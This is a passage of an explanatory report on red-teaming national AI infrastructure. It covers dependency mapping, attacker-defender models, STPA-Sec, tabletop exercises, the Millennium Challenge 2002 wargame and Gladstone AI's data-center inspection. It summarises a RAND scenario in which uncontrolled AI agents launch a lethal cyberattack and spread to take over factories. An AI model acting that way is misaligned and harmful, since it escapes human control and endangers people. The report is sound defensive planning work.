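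Regional experts are the most direct remedy. They read the adversary's language, know who makes its decisions and remember how its government behaved in earlier crises. They should join before anyone drafts the table, because people who arrive later tend to correct details without questioning the assumptions. Experts have fixed ideas too, so the team should ask them to cite a speech, a budget or a past action that supports each judgment.

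Two teams working separately can expose assumptions that a single team would miss. The control group gives both teams the same specification and keeps them apart while they fill in their tables. Suppose a team of engineers ranks an attack on the cooling system first, while a team with a former diplomat and two regional specialists ranks it sixth and pressure on a chip supplier first. The control group should ask both teams for their reasons and keep both options, since averaging the ranks would hide the disagreement. The method works poorly if everyone on both teams has had the same training and career.

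**Intelligence-based profiles** describe what a particular adversary has done before, including its usual targets, its patience and how it reacted to being exposed. A profile keeps a red team from assuming that the adversary shares the team's favorite techniques. But it covers only detected operations. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed in 2024 said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A profile therefore shows the least that an adversary can do, and the red team needs permission to go beyond it.

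### How AI-assisted hacking changes the levels

RAND set the operational capacity levels in 2024, when attackers needed skilled people for most of the work. AI can now do a growing share of that work. IT Brief New Zealand reports that security researchers and governments increasingly ask whether advanced AI could help find software flaws and automate writing code to exploit them. OpenAI expects advanced hacking ability to spread beyond a few American labs soon, as competitors adapt and openly available models improve.

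To illustrate with invented numbers, an OC3 team of ten people who work for six months puts in 60 person-months. If AI did 90% of that work, two people could finish the remaining six person-months in three months. Two hackers could then carry out digital attacks that once required a criminal syndicate, although they might still have to pay for computing and for access to a capable model.

Two hackers with an excellent AI model still have no legal cover, no drones and no spy placed in a company ten years ago. AI helps them most in attacks on software and least in attacks that depend on people or physical force. States can use the same models, so OC4 and OC5 teams also become more capable.

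Defenders benefit too, because AI can find flaws for them to repair, but infrastructure operators may benefit less than software companies. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that many industrial systems go years without updates, because they cannot stop running or because the company that wrote the software no longer exists. If AI finds a flaw in a cooling controller, an attacker can use it immediately, while the operator may have to wait for the next planned shutdown to fix it.

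Investigators have often treated a sophisticated attack as a sign that a state was responsible, but that inference becomes less reliable when weaker attackers can do the same work. Wildeford and Delaney add that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style. Both changes make deniable options more attractive to a state, because its operation is harder to tell apart from a crime. The ministry should therefore review the deniability and cost columns of its table whenever a much stronger model becomes widely available, rather than wait for the next scheduled exercise.

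## Finding hidden dependencies with maps and models

A table of the adversary's options covers only the parts of the infrastructure that someone thought to include. To find the rest, planners draw a dependency map, which shows what each part needs in order to work. They can then use a model to work out which combination of losses would do the most harm.

### Drawing the map

The team starts with a service the country can't do without, such as the invented hospital referral service, and works down through the layers. It asks the owner of each part the same questions:

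- What has to work for this part to work?
- Does it need all of those things, or is any one of them enough?
- How long can it run without each one?
- What would you need to restart it after a complete shutdown?
- Who supplies and maintains each thing, and who supplies them?

The second question helps distinguish a real backup from an extra point of failure. A second cooling pump makes a data center safer if either pump can do the job alone, but it adds another way to fail if the site needs both. The question about restarting often identifies parts that the other questions miss, since a site can run for years without a spare transformer and still be unable to reopen without one.

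Published frameworks can serve as a checklist, but each has gaps. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, divides a site's computing environment into four zones: computing, data storage, access (where users and outside networks connect) and management (where administrators configure and monitor the machines). It leaves the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a separate project. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025) lists five main components of a data center: computing, storage, networking, power and cooling. The definition of the "AI technology stack" in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) covers chips, cloud services, data, models, security measures and applications, but not electricity, water or staff. A team can combine these lists and add water,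 people and spare parts.

Site owners usually know their own suppliers but not their suppliers' suppliers, so a central team has to combine their reports. Suppose one owner reports relying on a "login gateway" and another on an "access broker". If the same contractor runs both, the two sites share a dependency that neither owner could have found alone.

The team has to protect the joined map, but an attacker could draw much of it from public information. Four operations researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School found in *Defending Critical Infrastructure* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2006) that public sources often contain everything an attacker needs to plan a devastating attack. They advise anyone who runs a public website to have an independent red team search it for material that would help an attacker.

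### Why ranking parts one at a time fails

Many organizations would use the finished map to rank the parts by the harm each one's loss would cause, then protect them in that order. *Operational Energy Vulnerability and Resilience* (Eisenberg and Alderson, 2024), a textbook chapter on military energy supplies, labels this approach "not recommended".

Brown and colleagues explain the flaw with bomb-disposal trucks. A town that can afford one truck would station it in the center. With two trucks, it would choose two different places, neither in the center, because that shortens the average response time. A ranked list of locations can't represent this change, because its top two entries always include the top one.

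The same thing happens with losses. Suppose three data centers supply a country's AI services. Site A supplies 50 units of computing, site B 30 and site C 20. All three need an identity service, which confirms that staff and programs are who they claim to be. The service has a primary and a backup, and either is enough. An analyst who removes one part at a time finds a loss of 50 units for A, 30 for B and 20 for C. Removing either the primary or the backup causes no loss, because the other takes over.

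If the attacker can destroy two parts, there are ten possible pairs. Destroying A and B, the top two on the list, removes 80 units. Destroying the primary and the backup removes all 100, because every site stops. The worst pair is the two parts with the lowest scores. A government that followed the list would protect A, then B, then C, and an attacker could still shut down everything with two attacks on the identity service.

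### Attacker-defender models

To avoid this mistake, Brown and colleagues model the whole system and compare combinations of losses. Their attacker-defender models come in several versions, and the fullest has three moves:

1. The defender protects some of the parts, within a budget.
2. The attacker sees what is protected and destroys the remaining set of parts that does the most harm, within its own limits.
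3. The operator reroutes work through whatever survives, to keep the harm as low as possible.

In symbols, the defender solves:

min(w ∈ W) max(x ∈ X(w)) min(y ∈ Y(x)) cy

Here w is a protection plan and W is the set of plans the defender can afford. X(w) is the set of attacks that are still possible under that plan, and Y(x) is the set of ways to run the system after attack x. The cost of running the system in way y is cy, which includes a penalty for demand that the operator can't meet. The calculation works from the inside out. For each attack, the operator finds the lowest-cost way to carry on. The attacker picks the attack for which that cost is highest, and the defender picks the plan that makes this highest cost as low as possible.

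In the invented example, the damage is the number of units lost, and the operator can respond only by switching to the surviving half of the identity service.

| Protected part | Worst single loss | Worst pair of losses |
|---|---|---|
| None | A: 50 | Primary + backup: 100 |
| Site A | B: 30 | Primary + backup: 100 |
| Primary identity service | A: 50 | A + B: 80 |

If an attacker can destroy two parts, protecting either half of the identity service cuts the worst case to 80, while protecting A leaves it at 100. If the attacker can destroy only one part, protecting A is the better choice. If the attacker can destroy three, no single protection helps, because the attacker can still destroy either all three sites or both halves of the identity service. Defenders rarely know how much an attacker can do, so Brown and colleagues recommend solving the model for a range of attack sizes.

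A person can check ten pairs by hand, but an attacker who can hit four parts of a 200-part system has about 65 million combinations to choose from. The defender's choices multiply that number, so real studies use optimization software that can find the worst case without trying every combination.

The model assumes that the attacker understands the system perfectly and wants to do as much damage as possible. Brown and colleagues call this assumption strong but prudent, because a less capable attacker can't do more harm than the model predicts. A defender may still spend money in the wrong place if the real adversary wants something else. The neighbor in the border dispute, for example, would accept less damage in return for deniability.

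Secrecy can also make defenses more effective. In a model of a border crossing, visible patrols and sensors raised the chance of detecting an infiltrator from 4% to at most 11%, while a hidden sensor field and surprise roadblocks raised it to 60%. Brown and colleagues doubt the absolute figures and expect infiltrators to learn about the hidden measures eventually.

### What the models have found

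The best published test of the obvious defense, which is to protect the lines that the worst attack would cut, uses a hypothetical power grid with 69 lines. The attacker can cut four lines and the defender can protect eight. With no protection, the worst attack costs $915,023 an hour. The best plan reduces this to $421,028 and protects only two of the four lines in that attack. Protecting all four, and placing the other four protections as well as possible, reduces the cost only to $538,192 because the attacker switches to other lines. That is almost 28% more than under the best plan, although it still achieves about three-quarters of the possible reduction.

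Brown and colleagues also draw on about 70 case studies, by their own team and others. In many of them, military officers studying at the school played the red team and gathered data on a real type of infrastructure from public sources. Brown and colleagues conclude that the most damaging attacks "can be nonintuitive". This supports the claim that the worst weaknesses are often not obvious, but they don't report how often the most damaging attack was nonintuitive. Sometimes the worst targets were obvious. In a study of an oil reserve, for example, the worst pair of targets was the two storage sites. They also found that road networks are remarkably robust and fuel pipelines are fragile, so a result from one kind of infrastructure may not apply to another.

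### Adding repair time

The table shows how much computing the country loses but not for how long. Suppose a destroyed site takes 26 weeks to rebuild, while the identity service takes one week to restore. Multiplying capacity lost by recovery time, as for the hospital service, gives 80 × 26 = 2,080 unit-weeks for A and B together, 1,300 for A alone, and 100 × 1 = 100 for the identity service. By this measure, losing the obvious targets is again much worse than losing the identity service.

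The best protection also changes. Protecting site A cuts the loss from the worst pair to 1,300 unit-weeks, while protecting half of the identity service leaves it at 2,080. The identity service would be the worst loss only if it took more than about 21 weeks to restore. That could happen if the attacker kept disabling it, or if the only people who knew how to rebuild it had left the contractor.

Unit-weeks can mislead in the other direction. By this measure, a week with no computing equals 26 weeks without about 4% of it. Most governments would find the total loss much worse, because no urgent work could run. Planners should therefore calculate both the largest immediate loss and the largest loss over time. If the government in the example can protect two components, it should choose site A and one half of the identity service, which limits the loss from the worst pair to 50 units and 1,300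 unit-weeks.

Brown and colleagues include repair time in their models where it matters, but in the grid example they assume that every line takes equally long to repair. Different repair times could change both the best defense and the 28% figure. Repair times for data centers vary widely, as the Gulf strikes and the October 2025 outage showed.

### Parts that do the wrong thing

An attacker-defender model works well for parts that either function or fail, but is less suited to a part that keeps running and gives the wrong command. For such parts, planners can use systems-theoretic process analysis for security (STPA-Sec), which Young and Leveson adapted from accident prevention in *Systems thinking for safety and security*. The analysis begins with the losses that the owner wants to prevent and looks for flaws in how people and machines control the system. Security staff do the analysis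 with the system's operators and experts in its field.

For a data center's cooling, the four steps might go like this:

1. **Losses and hazards.** The loss is a month without the referral service. The hazard is that the servers overheat.
2. **Control structure.** The team draws who or what gives commands, and what information comes back. A sensor reports the temperature to a controller, which runs the pumps, and an operator watches a screen and can override the controller.
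3. **Unsafe control actions.** The controller might stop the pumps while the servers are hot, or start them too late.
4. **Scenarios.** An attacker might falsify the sensor reading, or persuade a contractor to change the temperature setting. In either case the controller would follow its instructions correctly and the pumps would be in perfect order.

A search for broken parts would miss such a failure. In Northern Virginia, the battery systems that disconnected data centers from the grid were also following their settings. An STPA-Sec team would have asked when disconnecting is unsafe, but it would have needed to look at many sites together to answer correctly.

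*Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) tested the method at Carnegie Mellon University on a swarm of AI-controlled drones guarding a military base. The blue team used STPA-Sec to predict attacks and choose defenses. The red team used a modified version, without knowing how the system was built, and came up with 21 attacks. Blue had failed to anticipate 11 of them (52%), and 10 (48%) were at least partly successful. One successful attack exploited a rule that made drones automatically investigate anything ambiguous. The red team could create a distraction to draw a drone away from the real threat.

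The result shows that defenders with a systematic method can still miss about half of an opponent's ideas, but not that the missed attacks were the most damaging. The teams worked largely on paper, and Walsh and colleagues note that at least one attack needs a practical test to establish whether it works. There was no comparison with a blue team that used another method.

### The RAND data-center case

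*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) applies STPA to an AI data center that has to withstand a hostile state. Comer works at RAND, and Young is one of the method's inventors. They started with a generic design and the steps it had to perform, and removed every step and feature it could do without. They then defined how each remaining controller should behave and what it must never do, and repeated the process.

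This led to five design choices. The data center can work intermittently and tolerate delays. Its software is fixed and it has no network connection. Its equipment is custom-built for one purpose, few physical goods may enter, and almost nobody works on site. These choices remove dependencies, so there is less to map and defend. RAND's design for highly secure inference centers has similar restrictions and uses data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction.

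A ministry that chose this design would get better protection against theft and tampering but lower availability. A service that can be offline for hours is no use for emergency calls, though such outages might be acceptable for the hospital service, since a referral letter can wait overnight.

Comer and Young report that the method helped executives agree on a strategy in two days instead of two months. They also conclude that adding security controls to a general-purpose data center has limited benefits. But they are on the inventors' side, reporting on their own project, and they give no measure of how much safer the result is. They add that the work needs experts in each subject and a facilitator who knows when to depart from the standard procedure. A small country may have trouble finding either.

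### Dependencies that published studies report

Some dependencies are the same at most AI data centers, so a team can put them on its map before it interviews anyone.

The first group is foreign-made equipment. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report that draws on 21 experts, warns that Western AI data centers rely on some components from China. A hostile supplier could tamper with cables, cooling or power equipment before delivery, or stop delivering. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report that predicts longer delivery times for Chinese generators and transformers if China starts diverting them to its own sites. This is only a forecast, but it shows why planners should map repairs separately. If replacement parts for the invented sites took a year instead of 26 weeks, the same attack would disable A and B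 for a total of 4,160 unit-weeks.

Shared suppliers are another common dependency. Buyers have little power to demand better security because so few companies make AI hardware, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026). A weakness can also go unfixed because each vendor expects another to fix it. IAPS considers this one of the most urgent problems because attackers can exploit such weaknesses.

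Hardware management systems may be the best example of a part that a ranked list would miss. Small controllers on each server let administrators start, update and monitor it remotely over a separate management network. These controllers add no computing capacity, but according to the Foundation for American Innovation, an intruder who controls them could spread across a whole cluster. The foundation recommends treating the management network as one of the most sensitive in the building.

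Checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training so they can resume after a failure, have a similar problem. Thieves have reason to steal them because each is a portable copy of the model. Saboteurs also have reason to corrupt them, and developers may not notice the corruption until they need a checkpoint to recover.

### Gaps in the security standards

An operator could comply with the usual security standards and still have these problems. The Foundation for American Innovation compared widely used standards, including several from NIST, with the needs of a data center that trains frontier models. It found that the standards were designed for other environments, but that many of their rules are still a useful foundation.

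Much of the mismatch is about where to look for an intruder. Traditional defenses inspect the traffic that enters and leaves a building, but during training most of the traffic passes between chips inside the building, at speeds that may make ordinary monitoring impossible. Responding to an alarm is also harder, because stopping a suspicious training run wastes expensive computing time. The standards rarely cover the electromagnetic signals that equipment gives off, which a well-equipped state could use to extract secrets.

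Better standards are being developed. According to the agenda for a July 2026 workshop (NIST, 2026), the SL5 Task Force presented requirements for data centers that could withstand attacks by a nation-state, and RAND presented a standard for a lower security level. NIST took comments on Guo and Tomlinson's draft until September 25. Even when that draft is final, it will cover only the computing environment, so an operator could follow it fully without examining the cooling controls. A red team should check the parts that fall outside every standard the operator follows, since auditors have had no reason to look at them.

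### The US order to find critical nodes

The United States has ordered its own map of AI dependencies once. In October 2024, President Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25. It gave the Office of the Director of National Intelligence 180 days to identify "critical nodes in the AI supply chain", with help from several departments. The office also had to list the most plausible ways foreign actors could disrupt or compromise them. The deadline fell in April 2025, three months into the next administration.

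That order ended in June 2026, when President Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance and replaced them with NSPM-11. The new memorandum's public text doesn't repeat the task of mapping America's own weak points. It instead tells the intelligence agencies to study foreign AI technology. A classified annex, due within 90 days, could contain a similar order. The agencies may also have finished the original list, and they would have good reason to keep it secret.

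NSPM-11 does address some of the same risks. It gave defense, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies. These partnerships may include joint AI red-team exercises and better physical and digital security for data centers. NSPM-11 also requires national security agencies to buy models from several vendors. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) attributes "dangerous single-vendor dependencies" to NSM-25. But buying from three developers removes less risk than it seems to if all three rent servers from the same cloud company, and only a dependency map would reveal that.

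No federal agency is responsible for analyzing new risks to data centers, according to the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026). A government that orders a map should name an office to keep it up to date and put the task where a change of administration won't accidentally end it.

### Missing data and false precision

In 2006, Brown and colleagues were confident that planners could build accurate models of infrastructure and find the data for them. Alderson, who later developed such models with two of them, now disagrees. In *Rethinking Vulnerability and Resilience for Critical Infrastructure* (2024), he argues that nobody ever knows a whole system, that systems keep changing, and that "there will always be hidden dependencies". He thinks better planning and new technology, including AI, won't solve this. He wants governments to stop building systems with no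 slack and to invest in the ability to adapt, even when they can't justify the cost in advance.

His doubts apply more strongly to AI than to the systems Brown and colleagues studied. Power lines and pipelines stay in place for decades, and their physics is well understood. An AI service's software may change every week, and its owners keep their supply contracts secret. But an incomplete map is still better than none for a government that has a limited budget and must decide where to put its spare capacity.

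Nothing in a model's output shows that its map is wrong. Suppose that both halves of the invented identity service rely on one digital certificate, which nobody mentioned in the interviews. An attacker who revokes it stops all 100 units with a single attack, even though the government has protected the primary and believes that two attacks can stop no more than 80.

Precise results can also come from rough estimates. The figure of 2,080 unit-weeks depends on a guess that rebuilding takes 26 weeks. If the plausible range is 10 to 40 weeks, the loss from A and B is 800 to 3,200 unit-weeks. If the identity service takes between one day and six weeks to restore, the loss is 14 to 600 unit-weeks. These ranges don't overlap, so losing the sites is worse over time even though nobody knows the exact figures. If the ranges did overlap, the team would need better data before ranking the two losses.

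Alderson also warns that worst-case analysis requires an agreed measure of damage and leaves out less severe failures. The invented example has the first problem, because its worst pair changed when repair time was included. A team should therefore show officials the result under each reasonable measure and let them choose.

The team should also mark every link on the map as tested, documented or assumed, with a date. A backup that has carried the full load in a rehearsal counts as tested, and one that appears only in a contract as documented. The team can ask the engineers and technicians who run the equipment about the assumed links, which they can often confirm or correct in a few minutes.

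## Tabletop exercises, wargames and expert site visits

A government can check much of a dependency map without touching a live system. In a tabletop exercise, officials and company staff talk through an attack and their response. A wargame adds an opposing team that makes its own moves and tries to win. On an expert site visit, people who know how to attack this kind of building walk through a real one and look for weaknesses.

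A tabletop exercise is enough to find out who would make a decision, and a wargame is enough to test whether a plan still makes sense once an opponent reacts to it. A site visit is enough to check something visible, such as whether a spare transformer exists. None of these methods can establish that a defense would stop a real attack.

### An invented half-day exercise

Suppose the health ministry wants to know how it would cope if the hospital referral service got much worse without stopping. It invites 12 players from the ministry, the hospitals, the model's developer, the login contractor, the data centers and the national cybersecurity agency, and asks them to play their own jobs. Seven other people run the exercise:

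- Three people form a red team that plays the neighboring state, working from its one-page profile.
- A facilitator keeps the discussion moving and draws out people who have said nothing.
- An adjudicator decides what each move achieves.
- Two notetakers record each decision and who believed they had the power to make it.

The facilitator and the adjudicator also serve as the control group. They release new events at fixed times, even if the players are still arguing about the last one.

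| Time | Day in the scenario | New event | What the players must settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:20 | 1 | Login failures cut the service from 40,000 letters a day to 24,000. The contractor blames a software update. | Is this an emergency, and who can declare one? |
| 9:50 | 1 | A journalist asks whether patients' letters have leaked. | Who answers, and what can they truthfully say? |
| 10:20 | 4 | There are 48,000 letters waiting. The contractor wants to stop the login service for 12 hours and rebuild it. | Who can approve a complete stop? |
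| 11:10 | 8 | A doctor finds urgent letters that the model marked as routine. | Who can switch the model off, and what replaces it? |
| 12:00 | – | Debrief | |

The adjudicator can work out the results of some moves with arithmetic alone. On day 4, the players postpone the rebuild and ask 300 doctors to read 50 letters a day each. The doctors cover 15,000 of the daily shortfall of 16,000 letters, so the backlog on day 8 is 52,000 instead of 112,000. The adjudicator allows the move only after someone names the person who can release the doctors from their clinics.

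Other moves have uncertain outcomes. The red team asks its recruit at the contractor to corrupt the backup that engineers would use for the rebuild. The adjudicator consults a specialist, puts the chance of success at 30%, writes down the reason and rolls a ten-sided die. It comes up 7, so the backup survives. The control group should still list the backup as something to check, because the roll determined only how the rest of the morning's exercise would go.

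The debrief should last a full hour. The red team explains its aims and tells the players that it invented the leak to distract them. The facilitator then asks each player to write down, before anyone speaks, who can switch the model off. Suppose four write the ministry, three the developer and three the hospitals, and two don't know. This disagreement is a finding, and the ministry should give a named person a deadline for settling who can switch the model off.

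### RAND's Infinite Potential exercises

RAND has used a shorter format for decades. Its researchers ran one "Day After" exercise, about a conflict with Iran, six times in the first half of 1995, revising it as they went, according to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*. The current series, Infinite Potential, applies the method to crises caused by advanced AI. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reports hundreds of such simulations. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.) *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single scenario about an AI-designed virus had ten runs and 119 participants.

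Robot Insurgency is the scenario most relevant to infrastructure. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs that began in spring 2025. Each lasted two hours and required no preparation. Participants played the senior committee that advises the US president on national security, and the facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

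In the first turn, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, investigators establish that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories.

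The four sessions filled 50 places. Current or former senior US officials took seven, other current or former government staff took ten, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere took 33. One session included only one government participant, while another was made up entirely of them.

Participants had the most trouble with attribution. If China was behind the attack, they wanted to prepare for war, perhaps around Taiwan, but if a rogue AI was behind it, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. They could not do both, so they looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised.

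Participants also wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines, but they didn't know which ones those were, whether the government could shut them down, or how to reach all the companies that make and run them. They had no list of the infrastructure to disconnect first. Participants in one session said they might not be able to trust the phone network while they organized the response. They concluded that the United States had neither a plan for responding to such an attack nor the means to carry out a response.

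Smith and colleagues acknowledge limits to what these sessions can show. AGI was hypothetical when they wrote, and experts disagreed about its definition. Their list of missing capabilities includes only those that participants happened to raise. They changed the scenario slightly between runs and want many more runs before judging which policies are best. They chose to emphasize loss of control over AI because that risk might be large, so the exercises are not evidence that it is likely.

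European officials ran into similar problems with a less extreme scenario. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, report on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model for cyberattacks, and the government had funded the model's developer. The officials spent time debating whether they had a national crisis, because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as one. They also had no independent way to assess the model, so they depended on what its developer chose to tell them.

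### Millennium Challenge 2002

The RAND sessions had no opposing team. A team free to win can show that a plan fails, which may embarrass the people who paid for the game. Anderson and Dilegge (2015) write in *Six Rules for Wargaming* that teachers have long used Millennium Challenge 2002 as the "poster child for how not to design or run a wargame". Anderson was on its red team.

Congress had ordered the exercise to test the US military's ideas for fast, high-technology wars. It cost $250 million and involved 13,500 service members, some in the field and others at computers. Zenko (2015) reports in *Millennium Challenge* that a blue team of 350 people played US forces in a scenario set in 2007. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led a red team of 90 that played a hostile state in the Persian Gulf. General Buck Kernan, whose command ran the exercise, promised beforehand that the red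 team could win.

The blue team opened with an ultimatum that ended in a demand for surrender. Van Riper expected an attack, so he struck first. He sent his most sensitive orders by courier because he knew the other side could intercept electronic messages. Missiles from land, aircraft and commercial ships overwhelmed the fleet's defenses while speedboats full of explosives rammed it. The attack sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, in five or ten minutes.

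Kernan had the control group refloat the ships. Van Riper wrote in his report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), that the control group counted four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship, because the blue team needed the rest to continue. Nate Jones, then on the National Security Archive's staff, requested the report in 2013, but the Pentagon released it only in 2024, according to the archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed U.S. Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024).

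The control group then restricted the red team, which had to leave its air defenses in the open and could not fire on the aircraft bringing in troops or use its chemical weapons. From July 29 the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and gave orders to Van Riper's chief of staff. Van Riper stepped down as commander after six days. Later, when the blue team lacked the forces to take four islands, the control group told the red team to surrender two of them.

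Kernan answered the criticism that September, in the briefing *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He said the event was an experiment to test concepts, but Van Riper had treated it as an exercise. The real transport planes were available for only 36 hours, so nobody could wait for simulated chemicals to disperse. Kernan blamed the software for the loss of the fleet. The real ships had to stay in training lanes near the coast, and the simulation moved the virtual fleet to match, although the Navy would have fought from beyond the horizon. The organizers had also switched off some of the ships' simulated defenses because they kept attacking civilian traffic. Kernan denied that anyone had decided the result in advance, but he regretted using the words "free play".

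Part of this defense is convincing. Thousands of troops were waiting, and a fleet that software has put in the wrong place is poor evidence about a real one. But the software may explain less than Kernan suggested. Van Riper reported that a retired naval officer had re-examined the battle after the discovery that the fleet's missiles could not shoot down air-launched ones. Without any hits from those missiles, the fleet would have lost only one ship fewer. (This correction did not cover the fleet's position.)

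Officials' conclusions are harder to defend. According to Zenko, they told reporters that the exercise had validated all 11 of its major concepts, though Kernan said in September that only two of the four main ones were ready to go forward. In its final report, which Zenko quotes, the command admitted that it constrained the red team "to the point where the end state was scripted". An exercise with a scripted ending can train people, but its outcome is not evidence that their plan works.

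The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (2002) recounts an older cautionary case in which Japanese officers rehearsed the Battle of Midway in a game that sank several of their carriers. The umpires canceled the sinkings to avoid offending their superiors, and Japan then lost the real battle.

A control group can restart a game honestly if it treats the restart as a second game. Suppose the red team in the hospital exercise shuts down the login service by 9:40. The control group records that result, blocks the method the red team used and starts again, so that the players still get their morning's practice. The final report gives both results. The control group should also write down its reason whenever it overrules the red team. Lack of time, safety and a software error are good reasons. Kernan told Van Riper that a real enemy would never have done what Van Riper did. A control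 group should accept that argument only if it has evidence about the enemy.

The exercise did some good. The blue team's commander, B. B. Bell, told Zenko that everybody had learned from the defeat. Bell estimates that he later set up at least 20 red teams.

### Authority and probability

Games are good at exposing confusion over authority because participants have to use their authority in front of each other. Two offices can approve a written plan that says they will "coordinate", then each wait for the other when a contractor in the exercise asks for permission to stop the login service. The American and European officials in RAND's sessions had this kind of trouble, as did the Pentagon in Eligible Receiver 97.

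A game can also suggest a gap where none exists, because players may not know about the plan that covers it. This is more likely when analysts play officials, as they often did in Robot Insurgency. The organizers should check each apparent gap against the law and the contracts, and with the people who hold the real jobs.

Tabletop exercises sometimes reveal hidden dependencies too. After an exercise about an attack on critical infrastructure, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Examining Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity and Resilience* recommended action on "IT concentration risk", or dependence on shared suppliers. But players can discuss only the dependencies that somebody in the room knows about. If nobody from the login contractor attends, they probably won't discuss the backup.

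Games are a poor way to estimate probabilities. The scenario assumes an attack takes place, so playing it can't show how likely one is. The adjudicator usually guesses the chance that an attack succeeds. If the ministry played its exercise 100 times, the attack on the backup would succeed about 30 times, because the adjudicator put the chance at 30%.

Better evidence for such guesses is hard to find. Lakkaraju, Reinhardt and colleagues, of Sandia National Laboratories and Berkeley, argue that many national security scenarios are too complex to model from first principles and that there are too few historical cases to make up for this. For cyberattacks, the Atlantic Council's *Pathologies of Obfuscation* (2021) also observes that knowledge of the tools is split among separate groups, which creates uncertainty about a game's participants, data and scenario. An adjudicator may not know about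 a tool that would decide the outcome.

People still treat wargame results as forecasts. The newspaper *Die Welt* and a German military university staged a game in which 16 former officials, lawmakers and experts played out a Russian move against the Baltic states. Russia dominated the region within days, and Estonia's ambassador in London called the result "frankly insulting", according to ERR News' *German wargame simulating Baltic attack dismissed as 'insulting' and 'nonsense'*. The game showed one way events could go if the United States stayed out, but it could not show that this outcome was likely.

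AI may make it easier to repeat a wargame many times. George Mason University's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes an Arctic wargame in which an AI model played Russia against 15 NATO defense attachés and senior military representatives. The organizers made the model weigh its goals against the risk of escalation and produce one national decision per turn. A government could run such an opponent hundreds of times and look for moves that its own experts had missed. But the frequency of each move would reflect how the model behaves, and Russia might behave quite differently.

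### Gladstone AI's investigation

A site visit avoids some of these problems because the building is real. The best-known inspection of AI infrastructure is by Gladstone AI, a company that advises the US government. For its report, *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including intelligence officers, AI researchers and data-center builders. In November 2024, they and a group of former special-forces operators inspected a data center. The report's introduction mentions visits to "data centers", but the report describes only this one.

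The operators asked questions that an auditor might not, such as who made the fire alarms and which company had constructed the building.

| Category | Finding | Evidence given |
|---|---|---|
| Physical security | Protection was uneven. An attack costing $20,000–30,000 could close a $2 billion site for at least six months. | The visit, an operator's estimate of the cost and the site security lead's estimate of the repair time |
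| Hardware supply | Many parts come from China or have waiting lists of several years. One Taiwanese company makes 70% of the small controllers that manage servers. | Interviews and market data |
| Signals from equipment | Electromagnetic signals, sound or power use can reveal secrets. | Interviews, and a demonstration that worked out a small model's design from its power use |
| Software | Attackers have compromised code libraries that leading AI companies use. | A former state hacker and public reports |
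| Energy | New gas-fired power plants take five to seven years, and lawsuits add delays. | Interviews with energy specialists and state officials |
| Staff | Vetting is weak, and China puts pressure on researchers through relatives there. | Former intelligence officials and AI company staff |
| Cybersecurity | One developer left serious flaws open for months. | A former OpenAI researcher |

OpenAI told TIME that the claims about its security seemed outdated. TIME also reports that Harris and Harris heard of two real incidents. In one, attackers stole intellectual property from an American company's AI data center. In the other, an attack on a similar site failed to disable a component whose loss would have closed the site for months.

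The physical finding may be the most striking support for the claim that the worst weaknesses are not obvious. Harris and Harris write that every widely cited assessment they know of had overlooked the threat. They sensibly redacted the name of the component and the method of attack, since these details would help an attacker, but this means outsiders can't judge whether a competent defender would have ranked that component first.

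Most of the sources are anonymous, so readers can't tell how many of them saw a problem firsthand or whether several were repeating the same story. Nobody carried out the cheap attack under controlled conditions or compared the site with others chosen at random. One visit can show that a weakness exists, but not that every data center has it, despite the headline in TIME. Gladstone AI also stands to gain commercially from concern about AI security, and it offers private briefings on the parts it removed. The claims about supply are easier to check, because a government can count suppliers and ask for delivery dates.

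A government doesn't have to settle all these doubts before acting. One operator told Harris and Harris that simple, cheap additions would block the lowest-cost versions of the attack. If the additions cost $100,000 and a long outage would cost $200 million, they pay for themselves by lowering the chance of such an outage by 0.05 percentage points. Officials can ask for the unredacted finding, send an engineer to check whether their own sites have the problem, and fix it where they do.

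A more expensive recommendation needs better evidence, so the government should send inspectors to several sites, including some that nobody suspects of having a weakness, and have them use the same questions at each. Their notes should separate what they saw from what staff told them and what they inferred. For example, "the spare pump is in the same room as the main pump" is an observation, while "an intruder could reach both in five minutes" is an estimate that may need testing.

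### Choosing a form

| Form | Cost | Secrecy | Realism | Weaknesses it tends to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
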